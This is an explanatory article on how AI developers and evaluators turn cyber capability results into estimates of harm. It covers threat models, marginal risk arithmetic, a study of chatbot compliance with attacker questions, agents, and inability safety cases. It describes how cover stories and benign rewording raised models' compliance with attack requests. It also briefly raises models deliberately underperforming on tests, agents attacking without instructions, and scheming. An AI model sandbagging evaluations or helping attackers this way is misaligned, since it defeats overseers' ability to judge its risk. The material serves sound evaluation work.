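# Risk models and threat models in AI evaluation: from capability results to estimates of harm

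## What a risk model is, and how it differs from a threat model in cybersecurity

In AI safety, a risk model is a structured account of how an AI system's capabilities might lead to harm, and of how likely or how large that harm would be. AI companies, government institutes and academic groups already run many capability evaluations, which test what a system can do on set tasks. The people who read the results, such as a company deciding whether to release a system or a regulator overseeing that company, mostly want to know what harm the system might cause. A risk model provides the reasoning needed to estimate that harm from the test results.

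Cyberattacks are a good example of how hard it is to estimate harm from capability results, because evaluators can safely test much of the relevant ability directly, on real or realistic computers. Suppose a company is about to release a model that solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises, which typically require it to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system and retrieve a hidden string of text. That score alone isn't enough to tell whether the release is safe.

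It matters which exercises the model solved. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from NIST, the US government's standards agency, describes a wide gap in difficulty and consequences between common website flaws and flaws in hardened software such as operating systems and firewalls. A model could reach 60% on website flaws alone. It also matters how many tries a real attacker gets. If each try succeeds 60% of the time and the tries are independent, at least one of three will succeed about 94% of the time. That is enough for someone probing a neglected website, but an attacker on a closely watched network may get only one try before being detected. NIST writes that misuse risk is "not simply a function of model capabilities", and the exercises don't measure whether criminals already have tools that work as well, what else they would have to get right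 to make money or break something, or how many people want to try.

### The defender's threat model

Threat modelling is a long-established method in cybersecurity for thinking about attackers, and its similar name causes some confusion with risk modelling. A defender takes one system, such as the server that holds a hospital's patient records, and works out what on it is worth stealing or breaking, who might want to do so, how they could get in, and which defences are in place. Most methods begin with a diagram of how data moves through the system, marked with the boundaries where it crosses from less trusted parts to more trusted ones. The result is a list of weaknesses in rough order of urgency, which the hospital's engineers then fix or accept.

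STRIDE, which Praerit Garg and Loren Kohnfelder devised at Microsoft in 1999, is a checklist of threats to look for in such a diagram. The letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering with data, repudiation (being able to deny having done something), information disclosure, denial of service (knocking the system offline) and elevation of privilege (turning a limited account into a powerful one). At the hospital, the defender would ask of each part of the diagram whether someone could log in there as a doctor, change a recorded dose, and so on through the six categories.

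An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the root, such as reading patient records, and the ways of reaching it branching off below: stealing a nurse's password, exploiting a flaw in the web server, or bribing an administrator. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier did much to popularise attack trees in the late 1990s. Some branches require two things at once, such as the password and the phone that receives the second login code. The defender compares the cost of each branch with what a given attacker can afford, to get a sense of which routes that attacker would take.

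The cyber kill chain adds the order in which the steps of an attack happen. Engineers at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin described it in 2011 as seven phases: scouting the target, preparing the malicious software, delivering it, exploiting a flaw, installing a lasting foothold, controlling that foothold from outside, and carrying out the intruder's goal. An intruder following this sequence must complete all seven phases, so a defender can stop the attack by reliably blocking any one of them. Critics say the model fits insider attacks poorly, because an employee with a valid login can skip most of the phases.

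### The account of harm

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), written for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, uses "threat model" more broadly, almost as a synonym for "risk model". There the term means "a structured account of how a capability could lead to harm", together with how large or likely the harm might be. The paper notes that people in cybersecurity use the term differently.

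The hospital's defender starts with a system and asks who might attack it. A risk model in the AI sense starts with a capability, such as the ability to find flaws in widely used software, and describes what might happen anywhere once more people have it. There is no fixed target, and often no single owner whose losses define the problem. If a bank improves its defences and the burglars rob the bank next door instead, the first bank has succeeded by the standard of its own threat model, but a risk model has to include the second bank's loss. NIST similarly observes that existing frameworks for assessing cyber risk mostly serve to assess risks to one organisation, so anyone who wants to estimate an AI model's effect on everybody has to adapt them.

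A risk model also does not need to include an adversary. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) argues for keeping the two terms separate because "threat modelling" implies a threat actor, and some risks from AI have no clear one. Chin's survey covers environmental damage and the gradual loss of human control over AI systems, as well as misuse by criminals and states. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Chin quotes it, prefers "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

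Chin's reason carries less weight for cyber misuse, since somebody nearly always chooses to attack. (An AI agent that broke into a system without instructions would be an exception.) The difference in scope seems to be the stronger reason here. A security engineer who hears that a company "has a threat model" for its new AI system may reasonably picture a diagram of the company's servers and the people trying to steal from them, when the company actually has an argument about ransomware attacks on outside organizations such as hospitals. Writers still use the terms loosely. Halstead and Righetti write of the "data-damaging worm threat model" where they could equally have written "risk model", and NIST uses a third term, "threat profile", for much the same thing.

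There is also no agreement on how much arithmetic a risk model needs. Chin notes that in finance a risk model is a mathematical representation, usually one that includes probability distributions. Writers on AI put less emphasis on numbers and more on the pathway to harm, meaning the ordered steps that lead from a capability, through somebody's choices and actions, to damage. Chin therefore prefers the label "risk pathway modelling" and draws flowcharts without estimating anything. A company can use a flowchart to see where to intervene, but not to work out whether the harm would amount to a million dollars a year or a billion, and release decisions tend to depend on differences like that. Even a fully quantified risk model only estimates how much harm to expect, and Halstead and Righetti stress that someone still has to decide how much is acceptable.

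### What goes into a risk model

Following the cyber appendix of NIST's draft, Halstead and Righetti sort risk models by the type of attack, the capability that could enable it, the actor who pursues it, and the outcome. In an invented example, criminal gangs (the actor) use automated writing of convincing emails (the capability) to spread ransomware (the attack) through hospitals, which then cancel operations (the outcome). Changing any of the four makes a different model. NIST gives the example of a system that finds software flaws automatically. A criminal organisation and a state would use it differently, so this one capability calls for at least two models.

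NIST's own list has a different emphasis and includes the actor, the chain of tasks the actor must complete to cause harm, the relevance of the AI model's capabilities to each task, and the harm. The chain is the useful addition because harm usually requires a series of tasks to succeed, and AI may help with only some of them. For example, a gang that uses AI to write fluent emails in forty languages still has to collect a ransom and launder it.

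To break an attack into tasks, analysts often use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It lists attackers' aims, which it calls tactics, and the methods they use to achieve them, which it calls techniques. Getting a first foothold in a network is a tactic, and sending a deceptive email is one technique for it. The catalogue is more detailed than the kill chain and doesn't put its entries in a single order. NIST suggests using resources like these to look for steps at which an AI model would give attackers something their present tools don't. A risk model can therefore draw on material made for defenders. However, the catalogue covers only known methods of attack, and an AI model might make new ones possible.

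Much of the work on AI and cyber risk describes actors using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. The scale has five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, and comes from a 2024 report on how AI companies can stop outsiders stealing their models. The table condenses the definitions reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Each row describes roughly the most that an operation at that level can draw on.

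| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional experience | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Many professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
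| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The levels describe operations rather than actors. A major intelligence service can mount an OC5 operation but will use an OC2 one where that is enough. Halstead and Righetti therefore label actors separately, from TA1 to TA5, by the highest level of operation they can run, so a TA3 actor can run operations up to OC3. In their small survey, experts and forecasters estimated that there are around a million TA1 actors and about five TA5 actors. Because lower levels have so many more actors, an ability that becomes available even one or two levels further down may reach thousands more of them.

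The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. RAND acknowledges that combining funding, skill, staff, prior access and infrastructure into one number is a simplification. It fits AI poorly, because AI might supply some of these things without the others. No row of the table describes a lone hacker who uses a very good model to reach something like the technical skill of an OC3 team but lacks the team's servers and months of paid time.

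### Harm with and without the capability

Attackers do a great deal of damage without AI. The baseline risk is the harm expected without the AI capability in question. The marginal risk, which NIST asks developers to assess, is the harm expected with the capability minus that baseline. If the gangs in the invented hospital example already write emails good enough to fool most staff, a model that writes flawless ones will score high but pose little marginal risk.

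To estimate a baseline, NIST suggests starting with the current cost of a category of attack. Firms and public bodies already collect figures on reported attacks. A full estimate would also include spending on defences and indirect losses, such as revenue lost while systems are down. Where records are sparse, as they often are, NIST suggests combining independent estimates from experts. Some losses, such as those to privacy or national security, are hard to express in dollars.

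The choice of comparison can determine the estimated risk. "Without the capability" might mean a world with no AI, or a world with every AI model now on the market. NIST leans toward the second and tells developers to count existing models among the tools attackers already have. This comparison is natural for a company deciding on one release, since withholding the new model would not remove the old ones. But ten successive releases that each add 7% to the harm would nearly double it, even though each company could truthfully report a small marginal risk.

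### Putting numbers on it

The pieces fit together in a simple product:

**expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability that every step succeeds × damage per success**

The NIST draft describes three ways AI can raise a baseline, which correspond to the first three factors in the formula, though NIST does not write the formula in this form. "Accessibility" brings in more actors, "automation" lets each of them make more attempts, and "attainment" makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Damage per success could also rise if AI helped attackers reach richer or more numerous targets. Uplift is the general term for such improvements.

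In an invented example, a hundred criminal groups each try ten times a year to lock a company's files and demand a ransom, which makes 1,000 attempts a year. Each attempt has three steps: collecting staff email addresses, which works 95% of the time; getting a foothold inside the network, which works 40% of the time; and reaching and locking the files that matter, which works 50% of the time. Each successful attempt does $1 million of damage. The chance that all three steps succeed is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.19, so 190 attempts succeed and the expected harm is $190 million a year.

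If an AI system doubles the chance of getting a foothold, from 0.4 to 0.8, the expected harm also doubles, to $380 million, and the marginal risk is $190 million. If a different AI system instead makes the collection of addresses perfect, raising its chance of success from 0.95 to 1, the expected harm rises to $200 million, and the marginal risk is $10 million. An evaluator who tested only the collection of addresses could report a perfect score for a system that increases expected harm by about 5%.

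The foothold is the bottleneck in this example, meaning the step that most limits the attack, so making it easier raises risk the most. We can check this by treating each step in turn as certain to succeed. The risk estimate is then $200 million with perfect addresses, $380 million with perfect locking of files, and $475 million with a guaranteed foothold. Much of the work in a real risk model is finding the bottleneck. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the bottleneck for a destructive computer worm is writing an exceptionally powerful exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to gain access or control.

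Improving one step of an attack can make another step the bottleneck. Once the foothold succeeds 80% of the time, the weakest step is locking the files, which succeeds 50% of the time. If an AI system raised that to 100% as well, the total harm would reach $760 million. Either improvement alone doubles the harm, and both together quadruple it. A risk model that considers each capability separately, with everything else unchanged, will miss the combined effect.

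The example also shows why the original 60% should not be put into the formula as a probability. The hacking exercises are proxy tasks, which stand in for real steps in an attack and resemble them to varying degrees. NIST warns that cheap early tests can suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm. Tests can just as easily understate the danger, since a determined attacker may put more effort than the evaluators did into getting the best out of the model. Somebody has to judge how much a score on the exercises should change the 0.4 or the 0.5, and that judgement often affects the result more than the score does. The research group SaferAI has tried to make this step systematic with nine risk models that convert benchmark scores into estimates of yearly losses.

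### Where the simple product misleads

NIST gives an example of automation that it later withdraws in part. Suppose a task takes up 20% of the time an attacker spends on each operation, and an AI model does it instantly. The attacker can then carry out 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as many operations in the same hours. If everything else stays the same, harm rises to 1.25 times the baseline. The marginal risk is therefore a quarter of the baseline, which would be $47.5 million a year in the ransomware case.

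Other factors may well change too. The attackers presumably went for the easiest targets first, so the additional attempts could fail more often, and harm would rise by less than a quarter. Cheaper attacks could also attract people who had not tried before, and harm would rise by more. Defenders respond too, sometimes with AI of their own. NIST sensibly advises working out whether such effects make the estimate too high or too low and correcting for them, or using a model that includes them, though either is much harder than multiplying four numbers.

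Averaging across different kinds of actors can also give the wrong expected harm. In the ransomware example, the probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5 give $190 million if all the groups are identical. But suppose half of the attempts come from skilled groups, who get a foothold 70% of the time and then lock the files 90% of the time, while the other half come from beginners, who manage each step 10% of the time. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.5, but expected harm rises to about $304 million, because the groups that get a foothold are mostly skilled ones, who usually go on to lock the files. An AI system that brought the beginners up to the standard of the skilled groups would raise it to almost $600 million, even if it didn't help the skilled groups. It is therefore useful to split actors into skill levels and run the calculation for each. The probability for each step also has to be the probability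 given that this actor has completed the earlier ones.

Last, an expected annual figure doesn't show whether the harm comes from many small attacks or one rare large one. A 1.9% chance each year of one attack that costs $10 billion also comes to $190 million. Insurers can absorb 190 ordinary ransomware attacks a year more easily than a single loss of $10 billion. Frequent small attacks also leave records from which to estimate a baseline, while a rare disaster may have only two or three precedents. For rare events, NIST instead multiplies the damage by the increase in likelihood due to the AI capability, and estimates both numbers from expert judgement and case studies of past attacks.

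## AI cybersecurity assistants: high compliance with requests, moderate estimated risk

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that an AI system's success on hacking tasks is only partial evidence of risk, though researchers often present it as direct evidence. The paper also tries to show what the rest of a risk assessment would involve. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Lukošiūtė and Swanda, both at the technology company Cisco, asked three chatbots 100 questions that an attacker might plausibly ask. Each chatbot complied with at least 90% of the requests, and roughly half the answers were right, yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk from this kind of use as only moderate.

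### What a benchmark leaves out

Lukošiūtė and Swanda take their structure from a textbook by Rausand and Haugen, who divide risk assessment into three components. Hazard identification establishes what could go wrong, which here is a specific way of misusing a model. Frequency analysis estimates how often it will happen, and consequence analysis estimates how much damage it will do. Researchers identify a hazard when they choose which ability to benchmark. The results also provide part of the frequency analysis, because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. But the results don't measure the size of the damage, and they provide little evidence about whether attackers would want the tool.

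Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, even though ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write a decent email for anybody. The non-profit Anti-Phishing Working Group recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the shutdown of Freenom's free domain name programme. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails is probably not the bottleneck for phishers, though they allow that attackers may just be slow to adopt new tools.

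The drop suggests that phishers relied heavily on free domain names. It is weaker evidence about writing, since AI could have made emails cheaper or better in the same months without visibly affecting the total. Later figures give another reason not to judge harm by the number of attacks. In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), phishing complaints fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, while the losses reported with them rose from $18.7 million to $215.8 million. The average loss per complaint rose from about $63 to about $1,127. The FBI does not attribute this to AI, and a few very large losses could account for much of the increase.

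For the rest of the frequency analysis, Lukošiūtė and Swanda ask whether a technology would cut attackers' costs, let them attack many more victims at once, spare them from learning difficult skills, or help them get past existing defences. For the consequences, they ask who would adopt it and how much harm those people want to do, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it lets many more people attack.

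AI-written phishing emails seem to do well on all four adoption questions, but the paper rates their actual adoption as low. One explanation it gives is that researchers tested the wrong ability. Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that scammers send obviously dubious emails on purpose, because anyone who replies to one is likely to fall for the rest of the scam. If so, fluent writing is a poor proxy task for running a scam.

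*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes a later experiment with 7,700 participants that suggests a better one. A language model tailored emails to each recipient using information from web searches, and these got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing emails. The advantage held whether a person or a model had written the generic ones. This supports the criticism of fluency tests, but it also means that a low estimate for AI-written text shouldn't be applied to AI-assisted phishing as a whole.

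Lukošiūtė and Swanda also see a precedent in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as photographs, subtly altered to make an AI system misclassify them. They count more than 7,700 works on the subject that cite one landmark paper from 2013, and know of no documented case in which criminals used mathematically optimised adversarial examples to do harm. The precedent is a fair warning about research priorities, but it applies only loosely to hacking tools, because attackers write and debug code all the time and rarely need to fool an image classifier.

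### The 100 questions

The case study concerns an attacker who runs the operation and uses ordinary chat to ask an assistant for help with small technical problems. AI developers had already reported this kind of misuse, but most benchmarks tested whether a model could complete hacking exercises on its own, usually capture-the-flag exercises, where the goal is to find hidden text.

A model can have one of these abilities without the other. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), written by the model's developer, describes strong performance on such exercises as "necessary but not sufficient evidence" of real-world uplift. Lukošiūtė and Swanda would presumably agree that it isn't sufficient. Calling it necessary seems too strong, because a model that can't finish an exercise alone may still save an attacker hours of debugging.

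Lukošiūtė and Swanda picked common techniques from MITRE ATT&CK and wrote two versions of each request. The "intent" version reveals the malicious purpose, for example by requesting help with code that smuggles a file past a company's filters. The "prompt" version is closer to what an attacker would type. In this example, the user includes the same code, says the file isn't saving, and asks what is wrong. Some prompts add a cover story, such as a claim that the user is a system administrator.

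A model counted as complying if it did not refuse. Its answer counted as accurate if it contained the expected words or commands or, where the prompt asked for a script, if the script worked in a simulation. Each test was run five times. For comparison, compliance was also measured on two older sets of prompts: 40 from HarmBench, which bluntly demand things such as instructions for breaking into someone's accounts, and 100 from CyberSecEval 2, which ask for working code. All the figures below are percentages.

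| Model | Complied, HarmBench | Complied, CyberSecEval 2 | Complied, intents | Complied, prompts | Accurate, prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 8 | 50 | 64 | 93 | 55 |
| GPT-4 | 13 | 45 | 68 | 99 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34 | 60 | 81 | 90 | 33 |

Wording made a large difference. GPT-4 complied with 68% of the intents but 99% of the prompts. The paper concludes that refusals can't prevent this kind of misuse, which seems right because someone who asks how to wipe a disk beyond recovery may be protecting their privacy or destroying a victim's data, and the question reads the same either way. Any model that is useful to honest system administrators would therefore score about as high, so a 99% compliance rate is a poor measure of danger.

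Accuracy is closer to a measure of actual help, but the "roughly half" figure varies by model, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy was only a third. The published margins of error on accuracy, between 1 and 4 percentage points, reflect variation between repeated runs of the same questions. They don't include the uncertainty from using one particular set of 100 questions, which by itself gives a standard error of about 5 points for a score near 50%. In an informal note, *(Work in Progress) Building evaluations for cybersecurity assistance*, Lukošiūtė explains that the two of them based the prompts on how they themselves use language models, and tells readers to take the results with "many many grains of salt".

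An average over 100 questions also leaves unclear how much an assistant that is right half the time would help an attacker, because it doesn't separate minor mistakes from serious ones. Someone who gets a faulty script can run it, see it fail and ask again, losing only a few minutes. A wrong answer about whether an action will set off an alarm is more serious, because the attacker may discover the mistake only when the alarm goes off.

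The questions also skip parts of an attack where help might matter most. Lukošiūtė and Swanda count 23 prompts that touch on evading defences and 18 on keeping a foothold, but none on getting into a network or moving from one machine to the next. These steps often depend on the particular target, which makes it hard to write self-contained questions about them and grade the answers automatically. Yet the bottleneck in the invented ransomware example was the initial foothold, and no score on this test would show whether an assistant made that easier. Che, Poveda and colleagues later came closer to testing complete tasks in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, which took eight tasks a novice attacker might attempt and split each into harmless-looking requests.

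### How the authors arrived at "moderate"

Lukošiūtė and Swanda then answer their own adoption and impact questions for chat assistants. The table gives each answer and what it rests on.

| Factor | Judgement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | No significant reduction | Opinion; they measured no costs |
| Scale | Somewhat faster work, but no dramatic scaling | Opinion |
| Ease of entry | Quicker learning, but complete novices still can't carry out a whole attack | Opinion; they tested no novices |
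| Evading defences | No reason to expect a change | Opinion; they made no comparison with existing tools |
| Who would use it | A broad range of attackers, including state groups | Published threat reports |
| Novelty | Speeds up known techniques | Partly built into the test, which draws on a catalogue of known techniques |
| Number of attackers | Little increase, because users still need technical knowledge | Opinion |

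Only the row on who would use assistants rests mainly on outside data. Its sources include Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, published in January 2025. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) had concluded that attackers were no longer using AI just for productivity gains.

The other judgements are mostly expert opinion, as is part of the argument about phishing. Lukošiūtė's note credits Swanda, the security specialist of the two, with the view that writing emails isn't what limits attackers. Such opinion is useful, but experts can disagree about the same scores. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), one group of experts thought capture-the-flag results were very weak evidence of the ability to write real malware, while another thought the harder exercises were quite close to that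 work.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also don't define "moderate." They give no scale and no rule for combining the seven answers, so a reader can't tell how much extra damage they expect. They also didn't measure how well people do on the same 100 tasks with a search engine and their existing tools, though they recommend this kind of baseline to other researchers. Without it, the case study can't establish that the marginal risk is moderate. It does support the narrower claim that high compliance and middling accuracy are compatible with a small marginal risk, so those scores can't establish a large one either.

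The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) later commissioned a trial that made the missing comparison, at least for less skilled people. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 participants attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half with AI tools and half without. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the uplift from AI was not statistically significant, and that participants with AI almost never solved the harder challenges.

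This fits the view that a chat assistant doesn't turn a novice into a capable attacker, but it is not strong evidence that the uplift was zero. If each participant had passed or failed one test, a comparison between groups of about 78 people would fail to detect a rise in the success rate from 50% to 65% about half the time. Counting successes also doesn't measure partial help on challenges that almost nobody solves.

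Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend assessing adoption and impact before building an evaluation, so that researchers don't spend years on abilities that attackers will never use. They acknowledge the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, and that broad testing provides early warning. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities, particularly if they want to build defences. This is reasonable for defences, which take a lot of work, but less convincing for tests, because judgements about adoption can go out of date quickly.

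### Attacks without a human operator

The scores in the case study are for models from 2024 and are now out of date. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Models released after that estimate have exceeded the trend.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote that they might become more concerned about novices if an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and modify) without safety training did much better on their questions. OpenAI tested something similar in 2025 by training its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as good at hacking as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the trained model did well on the easiest exercises but struggled to solve even one of the harder problems, which were set on simulated networks. The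 researchers also thought that attackers would need models that could automate their work, not just "simple coding copilots".

Automation changes several answers in the table above. The judgement about skill is affected most, because Lukošiūtė and Swanda assumed a user who understands the attack, knows what to ask and carries out each step. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that the AI available in April 2026 gives many more people offensive ability than the language models of 2025 did, including people without special expertise. If an agent (an AI system that acts by itself over many steps) can choose and carry out the steps, the difference between a novice and a professional matters less.

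Agents are also a reason to reassess scale and cost. An attacker using a chat assistant can run only as many operations as they have time to supervise, whereas several copies of an agent can work at once for as long as someone pays for the computing. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models with different computing budgets on simulated attacks, including one of 32 steps on a corporate network. Each tenfold increase in computing produced roughly the same improvement, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker can therefore make up for some missing skill with money, although the price rises steeply. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an estimate by the evaluator METR that AI costs about a thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks both can do, but they do not apply it to their own case.

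They also treated the difficulty of building agents as a barrier. In early 2025, an attacker often had to write custom software around a model to make it act, which took considerable skill. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers have a financial incentive to keep improving such software and can often check automatically whether a change worked. A safety test with one fixed setup will miss those improvements. One skilled person could also weaken the barrier further by publishing a good setup for everyone else to use.

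Agents also change the argument about refusals, partly in the defender's favour. A single question about wiping a disk is ambiguous, but a provider has much clearer evidence of misuse when an agent breaks into a network, copies the files and then wipes the disks. This helps only when the agent runs on the provider's servers, and an attacker can run an open-weight model privately.

It is hard to guess whether agents would be better than people at evading defences. They might adapt quickly to what they find, or they might make so many attempts that somebody notices. Other constraints on attackers have little to do with hacking skill. For example, phishers who lost their free domain names in 2023 would still have needed new ones, no matter how good their software was.

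## The cyber inability safety case: when a weak test result is evidence of safety

A weak test result looks easier to interpret than a strong one. If a model can't find flaws in software even with skilled testers' help, it presumably won't be much use to someone attacking a power company. In 2024, AI developers mostly relied on this reasoning to show that their systems were safe, though they often left it unstated. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) write out this argument step by step for cyberattacks, using a hypothetical AI system. The authors, from GovAI and UK AISI, call it a proof of concept and warn that some of its claims could be false.

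A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers now also write them for railways, aircraft and offshore platforms.

The simplest safety case for AI is an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the claim that a system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. A developer who can't make that claim has to rely on safeguards that would prevent the harm, or on evidence that the system will behave well despite having the ability. Attackers can sometimes get around safeguards, but they gain little by doing so if the model has no dangerous ability.

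### From the top claim to a test score

The template uses a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. Claims are statements about the world that become more specific further down the diagram. "The system cannot help attackers" is too vague to test, but an evaluator can check whether the system scored below a set level on particular exercises. Evidence, such as test results or expert opinion, supports the claims at the bottom.

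Arguments are the steps that connect one claim to the next. Most arguments in the template either split a claim into parts, such as one for each risk model, or replace it with a claim about something similar, such as exercises instead of real break-ins. Each step has a side-claim stating what must be true for the step to work. For example, splitting cyber risk into risk models works only if the list leaves out nothing important. The diagram also includes known objections, called defeaters, so a reader who distrusts the conclusion can point to the step they reject.

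The table follows one risk model from the top claim down to the test results.

| Claim | Step to the next claim, or support |
|---|---|
| Releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Split attacks into conventional and novel ones |
| Conventional attacks pose no unacceptable risk | List the risk models and test at least the easiest |
| The system can't raise a technical non-expert to a higher skill level at finding or exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure | Replace real attacks with two sets of exercises |
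| The system performs below the threshold on both sets | Choose the ways of running the test |
| The system scored below the threshold in each kind of test | Test results, independent review, and evidence that testers drew out the system's full ability |

The top claim contains no number because Goemans and colleagues thought that nobody could yet test a system reliably against a numerical risk threshold, and that tying test scores to such a threshold would suggest more rigour than the method has. Their reasoning is fair, but without a number, someone else has to decide what "unacceptable" means, including how much risk the system's benefits would justify.

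Inability supports only part of this top claim. Evaluators can test for known kinds of attack, but not for attacks nobody has thought of. For those, the template relies on the developer to monitor what happens after release, revise the safety case if something new appears, and take the system offline in an emergency. The paper acknowledges that harm could arrive faster than anyone can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

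In the risk model from the table, the actor is someone with technical skills but little or no knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. This person has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend on an attack on a target such as a water company. The next level up is a cybersecurity apprentice, with one to three years of professional experience and a similar budget. The system counts as giving uplift only if it lets the analyst work at least as effectively as an apprentice.

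That definition leaves out increases in the number of attacks. In the earlier ransomware example, ten times as many attempts at the same success rate would mean ten times the harm, even if no gang became more skilled. A developer could therefore complete this branch of the safety case for a system that greatly increases harm. Goemans and colleagues say future work should cover larger and more frequent attacks.

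The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, one set for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. The tasks in the first set range from locating a known flaw using a short description, to finding flaws that existing tools can detect, to finding complex new ones. To set a threshold, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises with only internet search. The claim fails if the system raises the analyst's performance to the apprentices' level.

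Evaluators can run the exercises as a human uplift trial, in which people try them with the system's help, or as an automated test, in which the system works alone or with occasional hints from a tester. The human uplift trial is closest to the situation in the risk model. Goemans and colleagues recommend considering both methods, because an analyst might build an agent that does better than the analyst could by chatting with the model.

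### How much a failed test should lower the estimate

The template treats each claim as either true or false. Its authors suggest that probabilities would improve it, and a simple calculation shows why.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. They give it a test with no false positives, so a model without the ability always fails. A model with the ability passes 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the ability, and 20 of those would fail the test. All 900 models without the ability would also fail. So 20 of the 920 models that fail have the ability, and if the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops from 10% to about 2%.

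If the test detects the ability only 30% of the time, 70 of the 100 dangerous models fail. The chance after a failed test is then 70 out of 970, or about 7%, so the test has told the evaluators rather little. In general, if *p* is the chance before the test and *d* is the detection rate, then:

**chance of the ability after a failed test = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]**

The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. If evaluators begin at 50% instead of 10%, a model that fails the better test still has a 17% chance of having the ability, and one that fails the worse test has a 41% chance. Developers usually have reason to think that a new model is more capable than the last, so the same failed test should reassure them less with each release.

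Evaluators could estimate the detection rate in part by giving the test to people known to have the ability and counting how many pass. For a model, they would also have to allow for problems that don't arise with people. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the exercises are a fair substitute for the real task, a 70% chance that the testers bring out the model's full ability, and a 95% chance that the model doesn't deliberately underperform. Multiplying these gives a detection rate of about 60%, and a failed test then leaves a 4% chance that the model has the ability. If the testers did better and raised the 70% to 90%, that chance would fall to 2.5%.

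Adding more exercises doesn't always help much. Ten independent exercises that each detect the ability 30% of the time would together detect it about 97% of the time. But if the testers use the same inadequate software for all ten, a capable model could fail every one for the same reason. If there is a 20% chance of such a shared failure, no number of exercises can bring the estimated probability that the model has the ability below about 2%.

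### What the inference depends on

A low score on one set of exercises can't rule out harm by a route that nobody considered, so the list of risk models has to be reasonably complete. Developers can support this with published research, outside review and advice from national security agencies, which may know of attack methods that are still secret. The template also assumes that if a system can't enable the easiest attacks, it probably can't enable harder ones.

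That assumption can fail if only experts can use what the system provides. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes something like this in external tests on chemical and biological weapons. The model saved time for technically trained users but gave little help to less trained ones and sometimes made them do worse. Similarly, a model that reports ten suspected software flaws, nine of them false, might only confuse a data analyst, while a security professional could quickly pick out the real one.

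*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) recommends that reviewers draw up their own risk pathways, compare them with the developer's, and assess how much any differences matter. The review concerned an AI system that covertly pursues its own goals, but the advice applies equally to cyber misuse. If the reviewers find a credible pathway that the developer missed, the developer's list was incomplete. Agreement between the two lists is weaker evidence that the developer's is complete, since both groups may have read the same research and overlooked the same pathways.

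The exercises must also be no harder than the real step. Experts can judge this, and evaluators can compare the model's scores with those of people who do similar work. If working apprentices often fail exercises meant for their level, a model's failure is weak evidence that it can't do the real step. Most exercises are easier than reality in some ways and harder in others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that the company's cyber range, a simulated network, lacks active defenders and the clutter of a real network, which makes attacks easier.

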